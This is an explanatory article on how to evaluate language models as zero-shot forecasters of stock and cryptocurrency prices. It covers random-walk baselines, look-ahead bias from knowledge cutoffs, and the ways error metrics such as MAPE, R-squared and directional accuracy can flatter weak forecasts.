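# Evaluating large language models as zero-shot forecasters of stock and cryptocurrency prices

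## Prices, returns and zero-shot forecasts

In zero-shot price forecasting, a researcher asks a general-purpose language model for a future stock or cryptocurrency price without training it to forecast. The model may receive only past prices, or it may also get news or search tools. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, an early paper supporting the method, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, two models built for text, continued a wide range of numerical series about as well as forecasting models trained on those series, and sometimes better.

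Part of their explanation was that language models favour simple, repetitive continuations, which suits a series with a seasonal pattern. Daily market prices have little seasonality. Forecasting a price close to tomorrow's is easy, but reliably predicting how the price will change is very hard, and this causes most of the difficulty in judging these forecasts.

### Price, return and volatility

Take a stock that closes at these prices on five successive trading days.

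| Day | Closing price | Return | Log return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 102 | +2.00% | +0.0198 |
| 3 | 101 | −0.98% | −0.0099 |
| 4 | 104 | +2.97% | +0.0293 |
| 5 | 103 | −0.96% | −0.0097 |

The return is the relative change in the price over a period, so the move from 100 to 102 is a return of 2%. The log return is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later price to the earlier one. Log returns over successive periods add up to the log return over the whole period. Before rounding, the four in the table sum to 0.0296, the logarithm of 103/100, whereas the four ordinary returns sum to 3.03% for a stock that rose 3.00%. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970), a survey of the evidence on how prices move, notes that the two measures are roughly equal for changes under 15%.

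The horizon is how far ahead the forecast price lies, such as an hour, a day or a quarter. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period, and is about 2% a day for the four log returns above. If successive returns are unrelated, the variance of the return grows in proportion to the horizon, so volatility grows with the square root of the horizon. A stock with 2% daily volatility then has about 4.5% over five trading days and about 9% over 21, which is roughly a month. For that stock, a forecast error of 3% would be poor one day ahead but very good a month ahead.

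### Why the level is easy and the change is hard

One day's price change is small relative to the price itself, so price levels are persistent, meaning that today's price is close to tomorrow's. The last-value forecast, also called the naive or random-walk forecast, uses this by repeating the latest price, without predicting whether the stock will rise or fall. In the table, it gives 100 for day 2, 102 for day 3 and so on, and is off by an average of 1.7% of the price.

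The name "random walk" comes from a model of prices. In the version given by Lo and MacKinlay (1988) in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, the logarithm of today's price equals yesterday's logarithm plus a constant drift and a disturbance. The disturbance averages zero, and earlier disturbances do not help to forecast it. The drift is tiny at short horizons. A stock that gains 8% a year drifts upward by about 0.03% a day, against typical daily moves of 1% or 2%, so the model's best guess for tomorrow is approximately today's price. Fama describes a stricter version, in which returns are independent and come from the same distribution every day. In that version, past returns still show how widely returns scatter, but their order does not help to forecast future returns.

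The usual explanation for such behaviour is competition. If a signal indicates that a stock will be worth more next week, traders who see it buy the stock. According to Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, they bid the price up until it fully reflects the signal, which then no longer helps to forecast the price. A market is efficient in Fama's sense when its prices reflect all available information in this way, so only new information moves them by much. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper to the economics prize that Fama shared, makes the same point more formally. Over a day or so, interest is close to zero and risk hardly matters, so if there are no free profits, today's price equals the expected price tomorrow.

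Fama called full efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true, but the departures he reported were small. For the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, over roughly 1957 to 1962, the correlation between one day's log price change and the next averaged 0.026. Eleven of the thirty correlations were more than twice their standard error, but in samples that long a correlation of 0.06 is enough to pass that threshold, and it explains about 0.36% of the variation in the next day's change. If returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, a forecaster using a correlation of 0.06 would get the direction right about 52 times in 100. A simple rule of buying after a small rise and selling after a small fall beat holding the stock, but not after subtracting the 0.1% per round trip that even a trader on the exchange floor had to pay.

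Lo and MacKinlay found stronger evidence against the random walk. Over 1,216 weeks from 1962 to 1985, weekly returns on an equally weighted stock index had a correlation of about 30% with the previous week's return, far too high for a random walk. Rarely traded shares could create some of this correlation because their prices catch up late, but Lo and MacKinlay calculated that the effect is about 2% if a tenth of stocks go untraded each day. For 625 individual stocks, however, the average correlation was −3%, which they judged statistically and economically insignificant. The individual-stock result is more relevant to a language model forecasting one company's share price. Lo and MacKinlay add that rejecting the random walk does not show that a market is inefficient, because prices in a rational market need not follow one.

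Stock returns are more predictable over longer horizons. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reproduces figures in which the ratio of dividends to price explains 15% of the variation in the stock market's return above the safe interest rate over one year, and 60% over five. The Academy concludes that returns over days and weeks are somewhat predictable, but too little to leave much profit after trading costs. Prices also absorb news quickly. In a study of 88 US firms that announced their first dividend, the shares jumped about 5% around the announcement and then showed no significant abnormal return. There are exceptions, notably a slow drift in prices after earnings reports.

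Large daily moves tend to follow other large daily moves, but the sign of the later move looks random. Volatility is therefore partly forecastable even when direction is not. All of this evidence concerns stocks. The arithmetic of price levels and changes is the same for bitcoin, but the predictability of its returns is a separate empirical question.

### What a language model does when asked for a price

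A language model continues text one token at a time. A token is a fragment such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A researcher can prompt the model with a list of prices, which it continues with more prices, or with a question, which it answers with a number, often after written reasoning generated the same way. Unless the researcher supplies tools, the model produces these numbers without a price feed or forecasting formula.

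Some tokenisers split numbers awkwardly. In an example from Gruver and colleagues, GPT-3's tokeniser cuts 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. Changing one digit can change the whole split. LLaMA models use one token per digit, so they receive the same price list in a different form from GPT-3.

The program can take the most probable token every time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same prompt can yield 104 on one run and 101 on the next. Gruver and colleagues therefore draw many continuations, for instance 20, and take the median at each step as the forecast, or quantiles of the draws as a range. A researcher who runs each prompt once is scoring a single draw. Some draws contain no valid forecast. In *PRICE* (2026), a comparison of ways to adapt language models to bitcoin forecasting, an untrained model that had to produce eight future values in one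 go gave a valid answer in 1,182 of 1,441 cases (82%).

In zero-shot forecasting, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay as the developer released them, and the prompt contains no solved examples of the task. Few-shot forecasting also leaves the parameters fixed, but the prompt includes some past cases with their outcomes. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, or a small added set of them, by further training on price data. A prompt that lists 96 past prices still counts as zero-shot by convention, although the list is in a sense full of examples of which price follows which.

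A model that was never trained to forecast may still have seen the prices it is tested on. Its training text includes financial news, and quite possibly price tables, up to its knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. If it gives a correct closing price from before the cutoff, it may be recalling the price rather than forecasting it. Such recall inflates test scores, which is one form of look-ahead bias.

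A model's knowledge does not stop abruptly at its cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026. It defines this as the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", so the model may have patchier knowledge of later events. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs by asking many models 1,713 questions about dated news events and finding the dates at which the quality of the answers drops. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, in line with the developer's declared cutoff of November 2024, but the model's own answer when asked was November 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between.

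The training data of a model with downloadable parameters cannot be newer than the model's release date. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, started their test period on 1 May 2025, two days after the release of the open Qwen3 models. The commercial models in the same comparison came out later, so they may have been trained on data from the test period.

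### What researchers ask for and what they supply

Studies ask the model for a price, a return, a direction, or a range or probability. *PRICE* gives the model 96 past observations of bitcoin and asks for the next eight. Guo and colleagues ask for the log return of a stock's daily volume-weighted average price over one of eight horizons, from one to 126 trading days. They convert the forecast to a price by multiplying the current price by the forecast's exponential, so a forecast of +0.02 on a stock at 103 means 105.08. Other studies ask only whether the price will go up or down. Others ask for a range or a probability, such as an interval that should contain the price nine times in ten, or a 55% chance of a gain.

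If the latest price is known, a price forecast can be converted into a return forecast and vice versa, and either one implies a direction. A direction alone does not give the size of the move. A forecast range can be informative even when its centre is not, because volatility is partly predictable. For example, a model could correctly widen its range after a turbulent day even if it cannot predict the direction of the price. Success at forecasting one of these targets therefore does not guarantee success at another.

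The inputs also differ, roughly along the lines Fama used to sort tests of market efficiency. A model given only past prices uses what he called the weak-form information set, where the evidence for useful short-run predictability in single stocks is thinnest. Adding text brings in other public information. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists news, social media posts, company reports and earnings call transcripts among the texts that researchers use. Text gives the model something to interpret, but traders read and interpret the same text.

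A model with tools can choose what to look up. Guo and colleagues built a test environment with 11 tools for prices, technical indicators, rankings, market context and news, covering 500 stocks and about 2.1 million articles. Every tool returns only information available on the decision date, which is essential because a single later article can reveal the outcome.

### Close to the price, or right about the change

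Suppose the stock in the table, at 103 on day 5, closes at 105 on day 6. One model forecast 102.9, an error of 2.0%, and another forecast 109, an error of 3.8%. The last-value forecast of 103 has the smallest error, 1.9%. But the forecast of 109, which has the largest error, is the only one that correctly predicted a rise.

Subtracting the latest known price from each forecast removes the part that was already known, leaving forecast changes of −0.1, +6 and 0 against an actual change of +2. Zhang and Zhang object to common error measures on the same grounds, because using today's close as the forecast for tomorrow's often produces a very small error but is of no use to a trader. Guo and colleagues address this in their scoring, which gives zero to forecasts of no change and to forecasts with the wrong sign.

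The model that forecast 109 has not shown skill either. Its predicted change was three times too large, and a coin flip would get the direction right half the time. To show skill, its predictions would have to match the direction of real price changes more often than chance or a simple rule would, over many dates that all fall after its knowledge cutoff.

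## What each error metric rewards

Studies usually summarize thousands of price forecasts in one or two numbers, and the choice of formula can determine which model ranks first. The table below lists seven formulas that cover most of what researchers report. In it, y is the actual price, f is the forecast, and p is the latest price known at the forecast date. The error e is y − f, a is its absolute value, and Σ is a sum over all n forecasts. The last column shows the last-value forecast's score on the earlier example stock, which closed at 100, 102, 101, 104 and 103.

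| Metric | Formula | Last-value forecast, days 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, mean absolute error | Σa / n | 1.75 |
| RMSE, root mean squared error | √(Σe² / n) | 1.94 |
| MAPE, mean absolute percentage error | 100 × Σ(a / y) / n | 1.70% |
| sMAPE, symmetric MAPE | 100 × Σ[2a / (y + f)] / n | 1.71% |
| WAPE, weighted absolute percentage error | 100 × Σa / Σy | 1.71% |
| R-squared on price levels | 1 − Σe² / Σ(y − average y)² | −2.0 |
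| Directional accuracy | share of forecasts where f − p and y − p have the same sign | 0% |

These four forecasts had a MAPE below 2%, but their R-squared was much worse than that of forecasting the average price every day, and they predicted the wrong direction every time. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022), a tutorial on scoring forecasts, covers most of these formulas and finds that each one fails on some type of series.

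### What a forecast of no change scores

The last-value forecast needs no model, so its score shows how much of any result comes free. Its percentage error after h days is the size of the price move relative to the new price, which is close to the size of the log return over those h days. Suppose daily log returns are independent and roughly normal, with an average of zero and volatility σ. The return over h days is then normal with standard deviation σ√h. A normal variable with an average of zero and standard deviation s has an average size of s × √(2/π), or about 0.8s. Therefore:

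MAPE of the last-value forecast ≈ 0.8 × σ × √h

| Daily volatility | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| 2.5% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 21.9% |

Some people turn MAPE into an "accuracy" by subtracting it from 100. For an asset with 2.5% daily volatility, a model that is "98% accurate" one day ahead has only matched the last-value forecast, which repeats today's price. At thirty days the last-value forecast scores only 89%, so 98% would be an astonishing result. MAPE is therefore almost meaningless as a measure of skill without the horizon and the volatility. Dividing a model's error by the last-value error on the same dates removes most of the ambiguity.

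Real returns include more very large moves than a normal distribution would, which pulls the factor somewhat below 0.8, but the approximation is still good. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, measured a one-day MAPE of 0.817% for the last-value forecast on the S&P 500 stock index from September 2021 to July 2025. That implies daily volatility of about 1%, which is normal for a broad index. They also fitted five linear regression models with inputs such as interest rates, unemployment and momentum indicators, but these did slightly worse than the last-value forecast, with MAPEs between 0.848% and 0.876%.

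The formula also gives a rough check on studies that leave out the last-value forecast. *PRICE* compares its bitcoin forecasts for the next eight hours with those of eight specialised forecasting models and another language model, but not with the last price. At 2.5% daily volatility, the last-value forecast would have an average MAPE of about 0.8% over eight hours. The best of the four number formats that *PRICE* tried in zero-shot prompts had a MAPE of 3.01%. The last-value forecast would have had a MAPE that high only if bitcoin's daily volatility had been about 9%, compared with a more usual 2% to 4%.

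Newer models also struggle to beat this rule. In *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that supplies dated news events along with past prices, most of the 16 language models tested failed to beat naive baselines on market prices.

### Errors in dollars

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the price, so expensive assets dominate any average across assets. Suppose a test covers a coin at $80,000 and a share at $200. Model A misses the coin by 2% and the share by 20%, which is $1,600 and $40, for an MAE of $820. Model B misses the coin by 2.2% and the share by 2%, which is $1,760 and $4, for an MAE of $882. Model A has the lower MAE, even though it is ten times worse on the share and only slightly better on the coin. Model B has the lower MAPE, at 2.1% against 11%.

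MAE and RMSE also give more weight to the later part of a test when an asset's price has grown. A 2% miss is 80 points when an index stands at 4,000 and 120 points when it stands at 6,000. Hewamalage and colleagues still recommend both metrics when all the series have similar scales, because they avoid the problems created by scaling each error by division.

RMSE squares each error before averaging, so a few very bad forecasts can outweigh many decent ones. In the zero-shot bitcoin tests in *PRICE*, the model had an MAE of $2,064 and an RMSE of $2,721 when it produced all eight hourly prices in one answer. When it produced one price at a time, with each answer fed back into the next prompt, it had a lower MAE of $1,780 but a higher RMSE of $3,044. *PRICE* attributes this to occasional extreme values from the second method, though the two methods' scores also cover different numbers of valid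 answers. Which method is better depends on how much a rare, extreme error would cost the user.

For both metrics, y should be the price at which the asset traded. Some studies of neural networks smooth the price series and score forecasts against the smoothed version, which is easier to predict. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that smoothing alone can cut the RMSE of an S&P 500 forecast by 10 to 20 index points. Their last-value forecast had an RMSE of 53.16 points against real prices, so a model with an RMSE of 35 points against smoothed prices may be no more accurate than that forecast.

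### Errors in per cent

MAPE adjusts for scale by dividing each error by the actual price, which makes it lopsided. The last-value forecast has an error of 50% if a token rises from 100 to 200, but 100% if it falls from 100 to 50. The error of a forecast that is too low cannot exceed 100% unless the forecast is negative, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. A cautious forecaster who wants a good MAPE therefore has reason to aim low.

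Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, worked out the best forecast for each metric, given a forecaster's beliefs about the future price. For squared error, it is the mean of the possible prices, and for absolute error, it is the median. For MAPE, it is the median after the probability of each possible price is weighted by one divided by that price. This weighting lowers the forecast by an amount that depends on the spread of possible prices.

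For a price of 100 with 2.5% daily volatility and normal log returns centred on zero, the median, the mean and the forecast that minimises expected MAPE are nearly identical one day ahead. At thirty days, they are 100, 100.9 and 98.1. For a token with the same starting price and 5% daily volatility, the forecast that minimises expected MAPE at ninety days is about 80. Two models with the same predictive distribution for that token could get quite different scores if one reported the median and the other reported a price about 20% lower.

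Gneiting also simulated a very volatile asset value that often falls close to zero. One forecaster knew the data-generating process and forecast the true expected value each day. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97) and a MAPE about eighteen times lower. The informed forecaster did better only on squared error (5.07 against 7.61). Share prices are much less skewed than the simulated values, so the effect is usually smaller, but the prices of small tokens over long horizons come closer to that skew.

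Gneiting recommends telling the forecaster which metric will apply, or asking for a specific quantity such as the mean or the median. Zero-shot prompts often do neither. The basic *PRICE* prompt asks only for the next values as a list of numbers, so a model could reasonably return a mean, a median or one plausible path.

MAPE fails more severely when actual values are close to zero. If a token falls from $1.00 to $0.01, the last-value forecast has an error of 9,900%, and one such token in a test of a hundred adds 99 percentage points to the average error. The problem is worse for returns, which are near zero most of the time. If the actual return is 0.01% and the forecast is 0.5%, the percentage error is 4,900%.

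Rescaled prices cause the same problem. In one experiment, *PRICE* subtracted each input window's average and divided by its standard deviation, which left many of the actual values near zero. MAPE was 548%. Other metrics also got worse, so the format did hurt the forecasts, but the 548% figure mostly reflects dividing by values near zero.

A less obvious version of this problem may affect the paper's main results. After fine-tuning, the model had an MAE of about $416 on the validation data, while the paper's final comparison gives its MAPE on the same data as 2.19%. These figures would be consistent if bitcoin traded at about $19,000, but its price in that period was around $60,000. The most likely explanation is that the final comparison calculates percentages on standardised prices, whose zero point is arbitrary. If so, its MAPE figures are not percentages of the bitcoin price and can't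 be compared with MAPEs from other studies.

sMAPE divides by the average of the forecast and the actual price, so swapping the two leaves the score unchanged. It is still not symmetric in the sense that matters to a forecaster. If the actual price is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%, so sMAPE slightly favours forecasts that are too high. With absolute values in the denominator it runs from 0 to 200, and on returns it behaves strangely. Any forecast with the wrong sign scores exactly 200, however small the miss, and a forecast of zero also scores 200 whenever the actual return is not zero. The last-value forecast is therefore the worst possible forecast by sMAPE on returns, although it is close to the best by sMAPE on prices. If both values are zero the formula divides zero by zero, and *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a sales-forecasting system, notes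 that researchers need to state a rule for that case.

WAPE divides the total absolute error by the total of the actual prices. This keeps one near-zero price from ruining the score, but expensive assets dominate again when a study pools several assets. If a forecast is off by 2% on an $80,000 coin and by 40% on a $0.50 token, the pooled WAPE is 2.0%, while the average of the two separate WAPEs is 21%. *Phorecaster365* points out that these are different statistics, and a paper that reports "WAPE" without saying which one it used omits a detail readers need to interpret the score.

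### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency meant to stay at one dollar, so any model that answers "1.00" will have an error close to zero. Suppose a coin spends 165 hours of a week at $0.9998 and three hours at $0.98. A holder, or a lender who accepts the coin as collateral, cares mainly about those three hours. A constant forecast of $1.00 misses the drop and still has a MAPE of 0.06% for the week.

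Including stablecoins also lowers a model's average error without making its forecasts for other coins more accurate. A model with a MAPE of 2% on bitcoin and 0.02% on each of two stablecoins averages about 0.7% over the three.

For a stablecoin, a more sensible question is whether it will lose its peg. *StableEval Arena* (Wan, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gave six systems built on language models 30 days of data and asked them to classify the next seven days as "stable", "watch" or "stress". Of the 507 cases, 441 were stable, 45 were watch and 21 were stress. A program that always answers "stable" is right 87% of the time and misses every stress case. On a subset of 120 cases that keeps all the watch and stress cases but only 54 stable ones, the same program is right 45% of the time. The language-model systems reliably produced answers in the required form, but they missed most of the severe cases,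 and simple baselines remained strong on the full set. Accuracy, like MAPE, was a poor guide here because nearly all of the score comes from weeks in which nothing happened.

### R-squared on price levels

R-squared compares a forecast's squared errors with those of always forecasting the average price in the test period. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no better than the average. The average is a weak baseline for market prices because a recent close is usually a much better forecast of tomorrow's price than a two-year average.

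If an asset's price levels vary around their average with a standard deviation of 15%, and its daily changes have a standard deviation of 2.5%, the last-value forecast has an R-squared of about 1 − (2.5/15)², or 0.9722, because its error is the daily change. A model that predicts 1% of the variance of daily returns raises the R-squared on levels only to 0.9725, although that much skill could interest a trader.

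R-squared also depends on the length of the test. A random walk's price moves further from its average over time, but its daily changes stay the same size. Over T days, the variance of the levels around their average is typically about T/6 times the variance of one day's change, so the last-value forecast has an R-squared of roughly 1 − 6/T. That is 0.976 for a test of 250 trading days and 0.994 for one of 966. Sitaula and Opitz, whose test covered about 966 days, report a correlation of 0.9973 between the last-value forecast and the actual index. Its square is 0.9946, very close to the predicted value. They note that any forecast close to the previous level will often score above 0.99, and all five of their regression models had a correlation of 0.9971. In the four-day example at the start of this section, R-squared is −2.0 because the price barely left its average of 102.5.

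Some papers report the correlation, or its square, as R-squared. Constant bias or scaling does not change the correlation. A model that forecasts twice yesterday's price every day has the same correlation with the actual price as the last-value forecast, but its MAPE is about 100%.

Line charts of forecast and actual prices over time mislead in much the same way. The last-value forecast is the actual price line shifted one day to the right, so on a chart covering several years the two lines seem to coincide. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the error is the vertical gap. They suggest a scatter plot of forecasts against actual values instead.

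### Direction and the base rate of gains

Directional accuracy gives no credit for knowing the current price. The obvious benchmark is 50%, and it is often the wrong one.

Markets that drift upward rise more often than they fall, and the imbalance grows with the horizon. An index that gains 8% a year with 1% daily volatility and normal returns rises on about 51% of days, in about 56% of months and in about 69% of years. A model that gets 65% of one-year directions right on this index does worse than always predicting "up". Over a short test, the base rate of gains can vary widely. If a coin rose on 62 of 100 days, a model must score above 62% to beat always predicting "up".

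A model with no information about price movements can still gain a modest edge in directional accuracy by predicting "up" more often than "down" in a period when the price rises on most days. If it predicts "up" on 80% of days and the price rises on 62% of days, its expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38, or 57%.

*MM-FinEval* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the base rate can matter. The study gave 19 models material from 2,045 earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with analysts, and asked them to predict various returns and volatilities. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus had 100% directional accuracy on all eight volatility measures. But volatility cannot be negative, so any positive number has the right sign, and the 100% is not evidence of forecasting skill. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that volatility cannot be negative and treat the score as evidence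 that the models understand this constraint.

In Shu and colleagues' results for monthly corporate bond returns, several of the best models had directional accuracies between 70% and 90% for 2019, but between 30% and 40% for 2022. A simple possible explanation is that the models nearly always predicted gains, since corporate bonds gained in most months of 2019 and lost in most months of 2022, when interest rates rose sharply. Shu and colleagues suggest instead that markets became more complex after the pandemic, but unpredictable markets would push accuracy towards 50%, not 35%.

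Under the usual formula for directional accuracy, a forecast of exactly no change has no sign, so it counts as wrong whenever the price moves. This is why the last-value forecast scored 0% in the first table. A correct sign also counts the same whatever the size of the move. A forecaster who is right on 60 days with moves of 0.5% and wrong on 40 days with moves of 2% has a directional accuracy of 60%, but a trader who bet the same amount on each forecast would gain 30 percentage points on the correct days and lose 80 on the others. Some benchmarks therefore score direction and magnitude together.

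### Why good forecasts of returns are small

When forecasts are scored by squared error, a skilled forecaster should usually predict a small price move. People often distrust such forecasts because actual prices jump around.

Suppose that 1% of the variance of a stock's daily return is predictable and the rest is noise to the forecaster. The forecast that minimizes squared error is the predictable part of the return alone. It has 1% of the return's variance, so its standard deviation is a tenth of the return's. For a stock with 2.5% daily volatility, the best possible forecasts are typically moves of about 0.25%.

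Another model might have the same information but predict moves as large as the real ones. Its forecasts would have a correlation of 0.1 with actual returns and the same standard deviation, σ, so its average squared error would be σ² + σ² − 2 × 0.1 × σ² = 1.8σ². Always forecasting no change has a squared error of σ², so the model's error is 1.8 times as large even though its forecasts contain some real information about future returns.

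If the predicted moves have k times the standard deviation of the actual moves, and the correlation between them is ρ, the forecast's squared error divided by that of a no-change forecast is 1 + k² − 2kρ. This ratio is lowest when k equals ρ, and it is below 1 only when k is less than 2ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the lowest ratio is 0.99, at k = 0.1, and the forecast does worse than predicting no change once k exceeds 0.2.

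| Size of predicted moves relative to actual moves (k) | Squared error relative to no change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.80 |

If returns and forecasts are normal, directional accuracy is about 53% in every row except the one with k = 0, because shrinking a forecast never changes its sign. Shrinking doesn't change the correlation either, but it does change the error metrics. With daily volatility of 2.5%, MAPE is about 2.0% for the last-value forecast and about 2.7% for the full-sized forecast. Full-sized forecasts would need a correlation of 0.5 to tie with the last-value forecast. That corresponds to getting the direction right two times in three, and hardly any sound test of daily returns finds accuracy near that level.

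A language model that continues a price series realistically can easily score poorly on MAE and RMSE. Realistic continuations move about as much as real prices do, so a single draw from the model contains a lot of noise unrelated to skill. Taking the median of many draws, as Gruver and colleagues do, shrinks the forecast towards the centre and should reduce both errors. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the best forecast of a random walk over the next several weeks is a horizontal line at the last price, which practitioners sometimes mistake for a broken model because real prices never look like that.

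Small forecasts do not prove skill either, since a model with no information can also stay close to zero. A skilled model's small moves correlate with the real ones. Shu and colleagues compare two audio models. Voxtral often predicted values near zero and had a relatively low MAE, while Moss predicted large moves and had a much higher MAE. They criticise Voxtral as too conservative to capture market momentum and cite its poor directional accuracy, which was 21% for abnormal returns (a stock's return minus the market's).

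A score of 21% is too low for a model that is guessing, because reversing all its forecasts would then give 79%. More likely, many forecasts were exactly zero and so counted as wrong. The volatility results support this, since any positive forecast there has the right sign, yet Voxtral scored only between 24% and 51%.

All 19 models' forecasts of abnormal returns had correlations with the actual values that were close to zero or negative, so the small size of Voxtral's forecasts was not the problem. When the correlation is zero, the formula above becomes 1 + k², and every predicted move adds error. The abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 5.46%, so by the 0.8 rule a constant forecast of zero would have an MAE of about 4.4%. Voxtral's MAE was 4.3%, the best model's was 4.2%, and Moss's was 10.8%.

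## Baselines and tests of a difference

*Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) gave early evidence that a random walk, which forecasts the last value, is hard to beat. It compared economic and statistical models with a random walk for the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted average of currencies. The random walk did as well as any of them at horizons from one to twelve months, even though the economic models were given the actual later values of inputs such as interest rates.

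Later results have been broadly similar. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties* tested newer models and found none that consistently beat a random walk on squared error, although some predicted the direction of change significantly better. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), none of the four methods that combine many decision trees beat the random walk on the Canadian dollar.

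### From the last price to foundation models

A language model that forecasts prices faces the same opponent, along with several more elaborate ones.

| Baseline | How it makes a forecast | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | Repeats the latest price | The forecasts contain some information about the change |
| Drift, or historical mean | Adds the average past return to the latest price | The model knows more than the asset's usual rate of growth |
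| Always "up" | Predicts a gain every time | The model's "down" forecasts are right more than half the time |
| Momentum | Extends the recent price move | The model does more than follow a trend |
| ARIMA | Fits linear weights to recent price changes and recent forecast errors | The model finds more than simple linear patterns |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it | The model gets more from the inputs than rules trained on past cases do |
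| Neural network | Adjusts a large set of weights until it reproduces past outcomes | General pretraining can replace training on the asset |
| Time-series foundation model | Continues a series after pretraining on many other series | Training on text adds something that training on numbers does not |

The table orders the baselines from least effort to most, but those that take more effort are not always harder to beat. A neural network fitted to a few years of one stock's prices can learn noise and forecast worse than the last price. *Comparing Classical and Foundation Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Kourntidis, 2026) cites an attempt by Buczyński and colleagues to reproduce 15 published deep-learning methods for financial forecasting, most of which did not beat the naive forecast. It also cites a 2025 study by Rahimikia, Ni and Wang in which off-the-shelf foundation models forecast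 daily stock returns worse than gradient-boosted trees. *Forecasting cryptocurrencies in turbulent times* (Tatarczak and Humeniuk) found that a linear model using only the previous return beat more elaborate linear models for the returns of bitcoin, Ethereum and Litecoin. Beating five neural networks is therefore very weak evidence of forecasting skill if the comparison leaves out the last value.

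The most important baseline for studies of price direction is to always predict "up". A model differs from this baseline only on days when it predicts "down". If it does so on 20% of days, only 100 days of a 500-day test can distinguish the two.

### Baselines that do not fit the target

"Naive" can refer to different forecasting methods, some of which are easy to beat. In a study of returns, a naive method that repeats the last value predicts that yesterday's return will happen again. When returns are unrelated from day to day, its squared error is twice that of a forecast of zero, and its RMSE is 41% higher. In Kourntidis's tests on Microsoft's daily returns, the naive forecast had an RMSE between 0.0190 and 0.0248. ARIMA and three foundation models had RMSEs between 0.0163 and 0.0171, but a constant forecast of zero would probably have beaten the naive method just as easily.

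Seasonal naive forecasts, which repeat the value from a week earlier, cause a similar problem. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, tested six foundation models on five US stocks and divided each model's MAE by that of a seasonal naive forecast. Google's TimesFM had a ratio of 0.63 on Apple, even though its error was about 3% higher than that of always forecasting a zero return. If prices follow a random walk, the average error of a seasonal naive forecast over seven days is about 37% larger than that of repeating the last price, because it always uses a price from seven days earlier.

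Volatility forecasts need their own baselines. A GARCH model forecasts tomorrow's variance from a long-run average, today's squared return and its variance forecast for today. HAR-RV regresses realised volatility, measured from intraday returns, on its averages over the past day, week and month. HAR-RV produces no price forecast, and a GARCH model's price forecast is usually just the drift, so both are of little use as baselines for price forecasts.

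Econometric models are strong baselines for forecasting volatility. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, compared nine foundation models with eight econometric models on 50 assets. Only the smallest foundation model, Tiny Time Mixers, had a lower average loss than a logarithmic HAR model at every horizon, and the margin was narrow.

A model can beat HAR because of how its inputs were scaled. Upadhyay (2026) found in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* that Moirai 2.0, a foundation model, had a 2.9% lower loss than HAR on the five-minute volatility of Nasdaq-100 futures. But Upadhyay had scaled the model's inputs by a weighted average of recent squared returns, and that average on its own had a 4.5% lower loss than HAR, so the model made the forecast slightly worse than the average alone.

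Simple rules can also expose a faulty score. Upadhyay scored forecasts made every 30 minutes by their rank correlation, within each day, with the price moves that followed. A rule that always predicts a return to the recent average scored +0.35, which would be extraordinary if it were real. When he gave every one-minute return a random sign, so that no direction was predictable, the rule still scored +0.33. This happens because ranking within a day compares each price with later prices from the same day, and prices that turn out to be high for the day are mostly followed by falls.

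### Relative measures

A relative measure includes the baseline in the score. The example stock closed at 100, 102, 101, 104 and 103, so the last-value forecast for days 2 to 5 has errors of 2, −1, 3 and −1. Suppose a model forecasts 101.5, 101.5, 100 and 103.5, with errors of 0.5, −0.5, 4 and −0.5, and the stock moved by an average of 1.25 a day in the training period before the test.

| Measure | Formula | Model's score |
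|---|---|---|
| Relative MAE | Model's MAE / last-value MAE | 1.375 / 1.75 = 0.79 |
| MASE, mean absolute scaled error | Model's MAE / average one-day move in the training period | 1.375 / 1.25 = 1.10 |
| Theil's U | Model's RMSE / last-value RMSE | √(16.75 / 15) = 1.06 |
| Out-of-sample R-squared | 1 − model's Σe² / last-value Σe² | 1 − 16.75 / 15 = −0.12 |

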